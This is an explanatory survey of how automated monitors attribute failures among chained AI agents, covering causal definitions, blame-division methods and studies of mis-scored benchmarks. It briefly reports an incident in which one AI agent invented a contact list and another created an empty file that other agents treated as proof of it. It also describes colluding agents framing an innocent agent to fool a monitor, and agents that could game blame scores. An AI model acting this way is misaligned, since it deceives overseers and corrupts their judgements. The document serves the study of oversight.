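# How AI monitors assign fault among agents that depend on each other

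## Why a monitor can blame the wrong agent

An AI agent uses a language model to plan a step towards a goal, carries out the step with software tools, and uses the result to plan the next one. Companies now connect agents in chains, so that one agent starts from what another has finished. When a chain produces a bad result, the people who run it need to know which agent went wrong. Agents act faster than people can review them, so an automated monitor often does this job. Researchers call it failure attribution, which means identifying the agent, and often the step, that caused a failed run. It is hard mainly because a failure often becomes visible some way down the chain from where it began.

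A pipeline is a chain of agents, tools and people in which each works on what earlier ones passed on. In a hypothetical delivery pipeline, a supplier agent releases goods from a warehouse, a dispatch agent assigns them to a vehicle, and a courier agent delivers them. An order counts as late if its delays total more than 15 minutes. The supplier is upstream of the dispatch agent (earlier in the pipeline), and the courier is downstream of it (later).

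In case A, the supplier agent causes 20 minutes of delay, the dispatch agent causes 5 and the courier agent causes none, so the order arrives 25 minutes late. A monitor, an automated system that watches or reviews agents and judges their conduct, sees only the late arrival. It wrongly blames the courier agent because that agent handled the order last.

Parts of such a pipeline already exist. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents from the company Pactum that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and agents from HappyRobot that book freight for operators including DHL and Ryder. These agents still deal mostly with people.

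### What the monitor can see

The monitor in case A had too little information. A better one would read the trace, the step-by-step record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. If the trace records when each agent received and released the order, the monitor can subtract to find how long each agent held it, which is most of what it needs to assign fault. In less clear cases, a language model called a judge usually reads the trace and names who or what caused the failure.

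A monitor still needs to check a trace against what actually happened. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes an agent's transcript, or trace, from the outcome in its guidance on testing agents. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Reid and colleagues list three ways the search for a cause can fail. The record may be incomplete or scattered across several agents. The step that mattered may be hard to pick out even when the record is complete. Or there may be no such step, because the harm grew out of many actions that were each reasonable. They treat the first two as problems that better record-keeping would solve, which seems too optimistic about the second. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) planted defects in a simulated supply chain with six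 links, from raw-material certification to retail intake, and asked a separate model where each defect had entered. Even with the raw documentation, the model named the right link less than two-thirds of the time. The model was small by current standards, so a stronger one might do better.

Case A is easier. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for failure attribution, places the failure at the earliest step after which the task can no longer succeed. Once the supplier agent has taken 20 minutes instead of its allotted 15, the order will fail unless another agent can make up the time.

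### Four questions behind one score

"Late" is a single mark against an order, and it is easy to read it as the answer to four separate questions.

1. **Did the run fail?** Yes. The delays total 25 minutes and the limit is 15.
2. **Whose action made the difference?** The supplier agent's. Without its 20 minutes the order is only 5 minutes behind and counts as on time. Without the dispatch agent's 5 minutes it is still 20 behind.
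3. **Did that party breach a duty?** The delays alone cannot settle this. If the supplier agent left the order in a queue that it should have cleared, it did. If it spent the 20 minutes on a safety check that the seller requires, it caused the lateness and did nothing wrong.
4. **What should follow?** An engineer may want to repair the warehouse queue, the seller may owe a refund, and sometimes the right response is to do nothing.

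The dispatch agent shows why the second and third questions need separate answers. If its instructions were to release every order immediately, the 5 minutes it took were a breach, but they didn't change the outcome. Negligence law has long treated breach and causation separately. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) borrows this structure for a system that audits groups of robots and software agents, and reports each verdict under duty, breach, causation and harm. It distinguishes causal involvement, which means having made a difference to the outcome, from culpability, which also requires a breach. The system separately flags an agent that faithfully relayed what it received as a conduit.

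To answer the fourth question, an investigator must also identify the person or organisation accountable for the agent. Reid and colleagues call this principal attribution, where the principal is whoever authorised the agent's action. If several principals share one service account, an investigator can identify the agent at fault and still not know who is accountable for it.

### Where misplaced blame comes from

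Six sources account for most of the trouble, and each can arise in the order pipeline.

| Source of misplaced blame | Example |
|---|---|
| Inherited error | The supplier agent records the wrong street, and the courier agent drives there as instructed. |
| Inherited delay | In case A, the supplier agent's 20 minutes reach the customer as the courier's lateness. |
| Later mishandling of good work | The supplier agent packs the right goods, the dispatch agent swaps the labels, and the customer complains about the supplier. |
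| Broken tool or test | The clock on the delivery scanner runs 20 minutes fast, so a punctual order counts as late. |
| Pure chance | The courier agent takes its usual route on the day an accident closes the bridge. |
| Deliberate framing | The dispatch agent holds orders back only when a rival company's courier agent will carry them. |

Reid and colleagues describe an inherited error from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, which the other agents then took as proof that the list existed. o3 and three other agents spent four days searching for it. Those three had inherited o3's mistake, but that only partly excuses them, because people repeatedly told the agents that there was no list.

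A monitor can also blame an agent for correct work that a later agent misread. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which code correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair went into the final answer. A monitor that only traced the answer back to its source would end up at the code, which was right. Guo and colleagues therefore check at each handoff whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In their tests, information about which step relied on which gave mixed results by itself. Adding the handoff checks raised the share of correctly identified steps by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

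Broken tests are common enough to distort published scores. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models labelled every run, and people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The benchmark's verdict was wrong in 15.3% of the runs. The checking script rejected a completed task in 10.7% of runs, and the task itself was broken in 4.7%. For example, one task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The error rate ranged from zero among 24 runs on one benchmark to more than a fifth on two others. The sample included only recorded failures, so it can't show how often a benchmark passes bad work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench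 Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken.

Some benchmark developers now screen for such faults before they judge the agent. Crashes, login errors and interruptions at the model provider can end a trial before the agent has produced anything. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on the command-line test Terminal-Bench, excludes those trials, roughly 27% of the original set, from its failure analysis. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a builder model creates a customer-service agent, which then handles tickets. A fixed sequence of questions determines the blame for each failed check. If the test software failed, or an outage stalled the run for more than 90 seconds, the result does not count. If the builder left out a rule that the check depends on, the builder takes the blame. The service agent can be at fault only if every relevant rule is present. This procedure uses few resources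 and gives the same answer every time, but it assigns blame for shared failures by convention. If the builder omitted a rule and the agent also failed to ask the customer something essential, the builder takes all the blame.

Chance is harder to rule out as the cause of a failure because there is no faulty component to find. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on the same benchmark. Scores based on one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Some of the variation remained at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output least random. An agent can therefore fail a task on one run and pass it on the next with nothing changed, so a verdict based on one run may reflect chance more than the agent's ability.

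Framing differs from the other five sources because someone is working against the monitor. Du and Chen prove that colluding agents can turn an innocent agent into a real cause of harm, so that even an accurate causal analysis identifies it as a cause. Under their assumptions about the record and who holds the signing keys, the colluders cannot make a rule-following agent breach a duty, which is a practical reason to check for breach as well as cause.

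### What a wrong verdict costs

When a monitor blames the wrong agent, engineers waste effort debugging it. An engineer who trusts the monitor in case A rewrites the courier agent's instructions, but the next order is still late. Dong and colleagues similarly complain that developers end up working on the wrong component when benchmarks merge broken tasks, faulty checkers and real agent failures into one category.

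In reinforcement learning, a model adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, and the simplest rule for a team gives every agent the team's final score. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, object that an agent that harmed the result then gets the same reward as the one that rescued it. They trained pairs of models, a "thinker" that reasons and a "solver" that answers, and credited the thinker with the pair's result minus the result the solver got alone. In their main comparison, this method beat the shared score by 1.0 to 2.2 points on a standard set of mathematics problems for all four models they tried. On another set, however, one of the models dropped from 57.5% to 45%.

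Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that a shared score pushes each agent in the right direction on average. The mixed result makes sense because the updates are also noisy, as each one "carries every other agent's luck". *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that trains every agent on one collective reward despite this noise, with no individual credit.

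Training can still work when a fair amount of blame is misplaced, if there are enough runs. Over thousands of orders, the supplier's delays count against the courier agent's good and bad choices alike, so the difference between those choices still shows. This doesn't help a monitor that ranks couriers against each other. If one courier always collects from the slow supplier, more data only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

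Blaming the wrong agent matters most when the courier is a person. Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025), from the EU agency that studies working conditions, defines algorithmic management as the use of computer procedures to monitor, organise, direct and evaluate workers. Platforms collect delivery times, among other measures, and use the results in deciding rewards, discipline and future assignments. A delivery time alone does not show whether the rider or the kitchen was slow. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) describes error-prone algorithms that set workers' pay, discipline them and fire them, and the group's *AI Already Runs the Gig Economy* (2026) adds that many have "little recourse when something goes wrong". An engineer who repairs the wrong agent finds out when the next order is late, but a worker who loses income because of a wrong verdict may have no way to have it reviewed.

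### Kinds of evidence

Theories of causation can establish the correct verdict in awkward cases, such as when either of two delays would have made the order late by itself, but they cannot show that any monitor reaches that verdict. Work on scoring shows how much of the effect of luck and other agents a monitor can subtract from a result, given assumptions about what information the monitor has.

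Benchmarks compare judges' verdicts with labels, so they measure agreement with labels that may be wrong. Replay experiments depend less on labels. Researchers restore a failed run, change one step and let it continue, which shows whether that step mattered in the rerun. Other experiments show how easily agents can mislead a monitor, either by giving it only the agents' own reports or by including agents that try to shift the blame.

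Investigations of real incidents cover conditions that no laboratory test includes, but there are few of them, and dramatic cases are the most likely to become public. Workers and managers can describe how automated scoring affects people, but their accounts rarely establish whether a particular score was right. Court findings sometimes establish this for individual disputes, and they show what an organisation must be able to prove before it acts on an automated verdict.

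## What it means for one agent to have caused a failure

When a monitor names the agent that made an order late, it makes a claim about what caused that one delay. Philosophers call this actual causation, and they distinguish it from general causation, which concerns what tends to happen. "Smoking causes cancer" is a general claim, and "David's smoking caused his cancer" is an actual one. A supplier agent that is slow on most days may have had nothing to do with today's late order, so its average record can't establish which agent caused the delay. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) write in *Searching for Actual Causes* that the definition of general causation is mainly accepted, while that of actual causation is still debated.

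### The but-for test

The debate starts from the but-for test, which courts also use. It says that an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In case A, where the delays are 20, 5 and 0 minutes and the limit is 15, only the supplier agent's delay is a cause by this test.

In case B, the supplier and dispatch agents each cause 20 minutes of delay and the courier agent causes none. Either delay alone would have made the order late, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Neither delay counts as a cause under the but-for test, because the order would still have been late if one of the two agents had been prompt. A monitor that relied on this test would therefore clear both agents.

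The test also goes wrong when one act causes a harm that another would otherwise have caused, which philosophers call preemption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Similarly, suppose the supplier agent in the order pipeline wrongly cancels an order at 9:00, and the dispatch agent wrongly sends a second cancellation at 9:05, which has no effect. Without the supplier agent's command, the dispatch agent's would have cancelled the order, so the supplier agent's command doesn't pass the test even though it is the one that cancelled the order.

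The test counts too many omissions as causes. Suppose a checking agent should stop any order whose address doesn't match the customer's record, but it stays silent and the parcel goes to the wrong street. An alarm would have stopped the parcel, so the test counts the silence as a cause. It also counts the silence of every other agent that could have compared the two addresses, even if its job had nothing to do with them. Someone therefore has to decide which omissions to consider, and Du and Chen's auditing system includes one only where the agent had a duty to intervene.

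### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The most influential repair comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They describe a situation using variables and equations that define how each variable depends on the others. In case B, three variables record the agents' delays, and a fourth equals 1 (late) if the delays add up to more than 15. To work out what would have happened, an investigator overrides one variable and recalculates everything that depends on it.

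Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gave a simpler version of the definition. Let X be one or more variables that might be the cause and x their actual values. M is the model, u the background circumstances and φ the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
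2. For some alternative values x′, and some set W of other variables whose actual values are w, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. Changing X prevents the outcome, if necessary while holding some other facts as they were.
3. X is minimal. No smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in that model and those circumstances, ← means overriding a variable, and ¬ means "not".

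Anything that passes the but-for test meets these conditions with W empty, so the supplier's delay is still the cause in case A. In case B, the order is still late if only one delay is changed, but it arrives on time if both are. The two delays together are therefore the cause, and each one is part of a cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes.

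For the doubly cancelled order, the model needs extra variables that record whether each command took effect. The dispatch agent's command takes effect only if it arrives while the order is still live, and in this case it did not take effect. If an investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the supplier agent's command, the order goes ahead, so the supplier agent caused the cancellation. There is no fact the investigator could hold fixed so that removing the dispatch agent's command would let the order go ahead, because the supplier agent's command cancels the order whatever the dispatch agent does.

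An omission is a variable with the value 0. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, model a plan that needs two tasks. If an agent leaves one undone, that omission is the cause of the failure. If both are undone, the two omissions together are the cause, like the two delays in case B.

The earlier versions of the definition let an investigator set other variables to values they never had. In Halpern's example, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 version, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the earlier versions, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. Similarly, in Case A, the dispatch agent's 5 minutes would have made the difference if the supplier agent had taken 12, so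 an earlier version could count both agents as causes. Halpern admits that the right answer is unclear, since the law would typically treat the smaller polluter as a contributing cause.

### Degree of responsibility

Calling an action "part of a cause" leaves out how close it came to being decisive. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure this with a degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent's action. An action that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters must switch before the outcome depends on any one of the remaining votes, so each voter scores 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and scores 1.

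In case B, if we make one change and remove the dispatch agent's delay, the supplier's 20 minutes determine whether the order is late, so the supplier agent scores 1/2. The dispatch agent scores 1/2 by the same reasoning.

In case C, each of the three agents causes 10 minutes of delay, for a total of 30. Removing one delay leaves 20 minutes, which is still late, and removing two leaves 10, which is on time. Each agent's delay therefore becomes decisive after one other change, so each agent scores 1/2.

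| Case | Delays (supplier, dispatch, courier) | Passes the but-for test | Degrees of responsibility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 5, 0 | Supplier | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| B | 20, 20, 0 | None | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 |
| C | 10, 10, 10 | None | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 |

Under the 2015 definition, the degree is 1 divided by the sum of the number of variables in the cause and the number held fixed. This gives the same results in all three cases. In the cancelled order, the supplier agent gets 1/2, because the investigator had to hold one fact fixed, and the dispatch agent gets 0.

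Each degree measures how close one agent's action was to being decisive. Several actions can be decisive at once, so the degrees are not shares and need not add up to one. If breaking the bottle takes two rocks, both throwers score 1. The supplier agent that recorded a wrong address and the checking agent that ignored it would also score 1 each. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that the degrees don't behave like probabilities either. A company that wants to split the cost of a refund needs a method for dividing a total, such as the Shapley value.

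The degrees are more useful for deciding what to repair. In case C, an engineer can infer from a score of 1/2 that fixing only one agent would not have saved the order. Chockler and Halpern suggest a similar use in designing fault-tolerant systems, where no component should have a high degree of responsibility for a failure.

The degree of responsibility is a flawed measure of what an agent deserves because it falls as more agents misbehave. With five delays of 10 minutes instead of three, each agent would score 1/4. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this conflicts with a standard principle of American tort law, under which one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury.

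The degree also ignores the size of each contribution. Delays of 20 and 16 minutes would score 1/2 each, since either alone is enough. Chockler and Halpern propose weighting the variables, which would give about 0.56 and 0.44 with each delay weighted by its length in minutes. Weights make no difference when every delay was needed, because each agent then scores 1.

### Agents that react to what they see

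This section has so far treated each agent's action as fixed. But in a real pipeline, changing what one agent does often changes what the next one sees and therefore does. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) adapts the theory to this setting. A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process is a standard model in which several agents act step by step, each seeing only part of the situation. An agent's information state is whatever it bases its next decision on.

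Two poisoning stories show why this matters. In the first, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always takes the second if the water is still clean. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and so does nothing at the second. Preventing only the first poisoning would not save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. An investigator must override both decisions to change the outcome. Applying the but-for test to sets of actions therefore gives the odd result that the assassin's inaction at the second chance is part of the cause of death.

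In the second story, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. Under the 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death, because if the poison had stayed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink lacked the antidote, so the bodyguard had no control over the result.

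Triantafyllou and colleagues change the definition in two ways. First, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the altered scenario as it actually had. Any other action that has to change counts as a contingency, meaning a background condition. Under this rule, the initial poisoning is the only cause in the first story. Second, the cause and its contingencies must be minimal when taken together. Under this rule, the bodyguard is not a cause, because changing the assassin's action is enough by itself to change the outcome.

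Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the degree of responsibility so that an agent can't lower its own score. Suppose an assassin has two chances to kill and succeeds at the first. Under the Chockler–Halpern degree, he scores 1 if he would have given up after the first chance, but only 1/2 if he would have used the second, because an investigator has to override two decisions to change the outcome. Their version doesn't count an agent's own contingencies, so he scores 1 in both cases. Agents trained on the older scores could in principle gain by having a second failure ready.

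To compare the definitions, the researchers simulated a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. They analysed 250 games that one team failed to win, to find which moves by its two players caused the result. In most games where those players made 12 moves between them, the but-for definition wrongly treated at least three moves as parts of causes, judged by the new information rule. The 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition did so for at least two. The largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility in any game, after the violations were corrected, was between 50% and 112%, depending on the scoring method. Because the researchers themselves proposed the rules that define these violations, the simulation shows that the choice of definition matters, but not that the new one matches people's judgements better.

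One drawn game shows that a ranking of responsibility can depend on how causes are counted. Although each player had only five cards, the researchers found 19 combinations of cause and altered scenario. Counting each cause once gave the first player more of the responsibility, but counting more of the ways each cause could have made a difference shifted most of it to the second player.

### The cost of finding causes

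An investigator may have to test many combinations of actions, and 30 yes-or-no actions have more than a billion. Halpern proves that even deciding whether a single action is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large case. Alechina and colleagues prove that in simple pipelines, where each task depends on one particular set of earlier tasks, both causes and degrees can be computed quickly. If a task can be made possible in several ways, finding a cause is still quick, but computing degrees becomes NP-complete.

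*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs. The search tries changing different sets of actions and spends more time on the kinds of change that have already revealed causes. It skips any set that contains a smaller one already known to work. In ten-card games of Euchre, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion. It did almost as well on the hardest game tested, succeeding in 96% of runs, although those results could be checked only against lower bounds. In all the games, the search considered only combinations of up to four actions.

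Those results assume that the investigator knows every chance event behind the game, including how the opponents' random choices would have turned out after a different move. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic hid this information, the program had to average over ten guesses at it. The largest error in any player's degree was then at most 0.25 in more than three-quarters of runs, and 0.25 is the difference between a degree of 1/2 and one of 1/4. More computing power would not remove the error if the record contains too little information about the chance events.

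Reyd and colleagues offer approximate search methods that also work when variables have more than two values or depend on chance. Earlier solvers that stayed close to the Halpern–Pearl definition handled only yes-or-no variables and needed the system's equations. Instead of equations, the new methods need a way to test what a change would do, such as a simulator or the system itself. Someone must also write a rule for each kind of problem that estimates how close a change came to preventing the outcome.

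### Causing a failure without being at fault

Suppose the supplier agent records the wrong street and the courier agent delivers the parcel there, as instructed. If the courier had refused, the parcel would not have gone to the wrong address, so its action passes the but-for test and scores 1, the same as the supplier's mistake. The score correctly reflects the courier's causal involvement, but the courier is not culpable, because it did what it was supposed to do.

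Chockler and Halpern capture part of this difference with a degree of blame, which is the average of the agent's degree of responsibility over all the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. If the courier agent had reason to think that one address in a hundred was wrong, its degree of blame for the misdelivery is 0.01. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten in which one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but all ten have blame 1/10.

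An investigator can also ask what the agent should have believed. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure has no blame based on what they believed, but a lawyer may argue that a competent doctor would have known. By the same standard, the courier agent's blame rises if the order included a note with the right street. A high degree of blame does not establish culpability, however. An agent ordered to deliver to an address it knows is wrong has blame 1, but it has not breached its duty to follow instructions.

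The same averaging can represent an investigator's uncertainty about an agent that never had a chance to act. Alechina and colleagues describe a roadworks plan in which one contractor skips two tasks, and skipping the first prevents a second contractor from laying cables. If the second contractor would have done the work, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it would not have turned up anyway, the cause includes three undone tasks and its degree of responsibility is 1/3. The investigator can't tell from the record which is true. If the investigator thought the two equally likely, the second contractor's blame would be 1/6. Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that agents intend to do their tasks unless there is evidence against it, which would reduce the blame to 0. This seems the right default for a downstream agent, which would otherwise take some blame for work it never received.

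### Who chooses the model?

One objection to all these definitions is that the verdict depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern gives an example in which lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to start a forest fire. In the simplest model, the two together are the cause. But if the model adds a variable for "the match alone started the fire", the lightning becomes the cause and the match is not part of any cause.

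The same trick works on case B. Suppose the log has a field for "late because of dispatch alone", and in the model an order is late if the supplier agent was slow or this field is true. The field is false in case B because both agents were slow. If we hold it false and remove the supplier's delay, the order is on time. The supplier agent is now the only cause and the dispatch agent scores 0, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

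Halpern regards this as a strength. A modeler who includes only that variable is interested in whether the lightning was responsible, and in a model that also has variables for the other ways the fire could have started, both events are causes. This answer is reasonable for a neutral investigator, but less reassuring when the company that runs the dispatch agent also designs the log.

A second difficulty is deciding which alternatives to consider. In case A, suppose the courier agent could have saved 10 minutes by taking an unusual shortcut. The total would then have been 15 minutes, within the limit. Keeping to the usual route now passes the but-for test, so the courier agent scores 1 along with the supplier agent.

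Halpern (2008) concludes in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that equations alone are not enough to identify causes, and adds a theory of what normally happens. In a later version, an investigator ignores any altered scenario that is less normal than what actually occurred. Taking the shortcut would have been less normal than what the courier agent did, so the courier is no longer a cause. A prompt supplier agent is more normal than a slow one, so the supplier's delay still counts as a cause.

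This does not fix every case. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that in the bodyguard story, a plausible ranking of what is normal leaves the death with no cause. It is also hard to define "normal". If it means following instructions, the causal verdict already includes a judgement about duty, which blurs the line between involvement and culpability. If it means what agents usually do, a courier agent that ignores an instruction to take the shortcut is not counted as a cause whenever most other couriers ignore it too.

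Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. A monitor's operators can write down the variables, and what counts as normal conduct, before any order goes wrong. People could still dispute those choices, but nobody could have made them to suit a particular verdict.

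## Scoring an agent without charging it for luck or for others' mistakes

Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to one, so a seller that wants to split the cost of a refund needs another method. Someone who trains or ranks agents needs a score that ignores whatever an agent could not influence. A method that solves one of these problems can do badly at the other.

### Ways to divide the blame

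*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several ways to divide blame. Most come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to share what a group produces together. These methods divide the group's inefficiency, Δ = J(π\*) − J(π), where J(π) is the total reward the agents can expect from the way they behave, π, and J(π\*) is the total they could expect from the best they could do together, π\*.

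The same subtraction works for part of the group. For any set S of agents, Δ(S) is the amount the return would rise if the agents in S did their best while the others acted as before. Suppose an order earns 1 if it is on time and 0 if it is late, and that an agent at its best adds no delay. In case C, each of the three agents causes 10 minutes of delay. Correcting one agent leaves 20 minutes, still over the limit of 15, so Δ(S) is 0 for each agent alone. Correcting any two leaves 10 minutes, so the order is on time and Δ(S) is 1 for every pair.

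The simplest method, marginal contribution, charges each agent with what it could have improved alone. In case C that is 0 for everyone.

The Shapley value imagines correcting the agents one after another. It charges each agent with the improvement that comes at its turn, averaged over every possible sequence. In case C, the second correction always saves the order. Each agent comes second in two of the six sequences, so each gets 1/3. For n agents, the general formula for agent i's blame is

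β(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of other agents and |S| is the number of agents in S.

The Banzhaf index replaces the weight in the first bracket with 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so that every set of other agents counts equally. In case C, each agent has two colleagues, and an investigator could correct neither, only the first, only the second, or both. The agent makes the difference in two of those four situations, so its blame is 1/2. The three agents' blame adds up to 1.5, which is more than the total inefficiency.

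The last method, max-efficient rationality, assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group of agents for more than that group could have prevented. No single agent could have prevented anything in case C, so each gets 0.

| Method | Case A (20, 5, 0) | Case B (20, 20, 0) | Case C (10, 10, 10) | Total in case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
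| Max-efficient rationality | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 |

The Banzhaf figures equal the degrees of responsibility in all three cases, but this is a coincidence. With four delays of 10 minutes, for example, the Banzhaf index is 3/8 and the degree of responsibility is 1/3.

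Marginal contribution can also assign too much blame. Suppose a wrong address passes through all three agents and any one of them could have corrected it. Marginal contribution then gives each agent the full blame of 1, for a total of 3, while the Shapley value still gives each 1/3. Max-efficient rationality allows any split that adds up to 1, including one that puts all the blame on the courier agent, so it needs a separate rule for breaking ties.

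Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of four agents that were rewarded for taking up certain formations. When one agent could have fixed the formation alone, marginal contribution assigned more total blame than the inefficiency. When the fix took at least two agents, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, and the Banzhaf index assigned too much. The total blame under the Shapley value matched the inefficiency every time. The Shapley value is the only method that assigns all the blame, treats agents with equal contributions equally, and bases each agent's blame only on its own marginal contributions, so that its blame rises as they rise.

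The methods give different results for case C because of the 15-minute limit. If the seller instead lost money for every minute of delay, the three delays would add up, and all four methods would assign each agent its own 10 minutes. A monitor's designers can avoid much of this disagreement by scoring minutes instead of late orders, provided the seller cares about minutes.

None of these numbers measures culpability. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a crash at a junction. One driver ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash. The other was driving legally but would probably have escaped it by speeding. A method based only on outcomes puts more blame on the law-abiding driver. In the same way, if the courier agent in case A could have saved the order with an unusual shortcut, the Shapley value splits the blame equally between it and the slow supplier. Comparing agents with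 the best they could have done is harsh, and a monitor's designers may prefer to define "best" as what each agent's instructions required.

### When doing better brings more blame

A score used to reward or train agents should not penalize them for improving. If only one agent changes its behaviour and the group does at least as well as before, that agent's blame must not rise. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this property performance monotonicity. Marginal contribution has it, but the Shapley value does not.

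The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. They earn nothing if both choose 0, and they earn 2 if both choose 2 or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Every other combination earns 0.9.

Suppose both agents choose 0. Either could have raised the earnings to 2 by choosing 2 instead, so they share the blame for an inefficiency of 2 equally, and each gets 1. Now the first agent switches to 1, which raises the earnings to 0.9 and reduces the inefficiency to 1.1. The second agent can no longer raise the earnings, because the pair earns 0.9 whatever it chooses. The first agent is therefore blamed for the entire 1.1, so its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though its switch helped the group. If its training rewarded low blame, it would learn to switch back to 0.

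Any method other than the Shapley value also gives those numbers if it assigns all the blame, treats equal agents equally and assigns no blame to agents that could not have made a difference. So no method can have those three properties and also satisfy performance monotonicity.

The same problem appears in a second, less contrived simulation. One agent moved a piece across a grid where some squares carried a penalty, and another could overrule its moves by taking a penalty itself. The second agent learned when to intervene from a model of the first agent's behavior, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy. With an accurate model, the second agent was doing its job as well as possible, so its blame should have been at its lowest. This was true under marginal contribution but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

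Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For every group of agents, it takes the amount by which the group could have improved the outcome and divides it equally among the members that matter in at least one combination. It then averages each agent's shares over all the groups. In case C each agent gets 4/21 of the blame, for a total of 4/7. The method never assigns more blame than there is, and improvement never raises an agent's blame as long as the list of agents that matter stays the same. But 3/7 of the blame for the late order goes to nobody, so the seller could not use the method to divide a refund. In case A the supplier agent gets only 4/7 of the blame, even though it was the only cause.

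### When the monitor is unsure what an agent did

The calculations above assume that the monitor knows how every agent behaved, but it usually has to estimate this. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest a safeguard they call Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Under this rule, uncertainty about the agents' behavior must never raise an agent's blame above what it would be if the monitor knew exactly how they all behaved.

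Suppose that in case A the log does not record when the supplier agent handed the order over. The supplier and dispatch agents took 25 minutes between them, and the monitor can only determine that the supplier took between 8 and 20. If the monitor uses the midpoint, it assigns 14 minutes to the supplier and 11 to the dispatch agent. Under those estimates, correcting either delay would have saved the order, so the Shapley value gives each agent 1/2 of the blame. But the supplier actually took 20 minutes, so the dispatch agent took only 5 and its blame should be 0.

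To satisfy the rule, the monitor calculates each agent's blame under every possibility and keeps the lowest value. The dispatch agent's lowest is 0, which is correct. But the supplier's lowest is also 0, because if it took only 8 minutes, the dispatch agent's 17 minutes alone made the order late. This protects the innocent agent, but the monitor assigns no blame to anyone for the late order.

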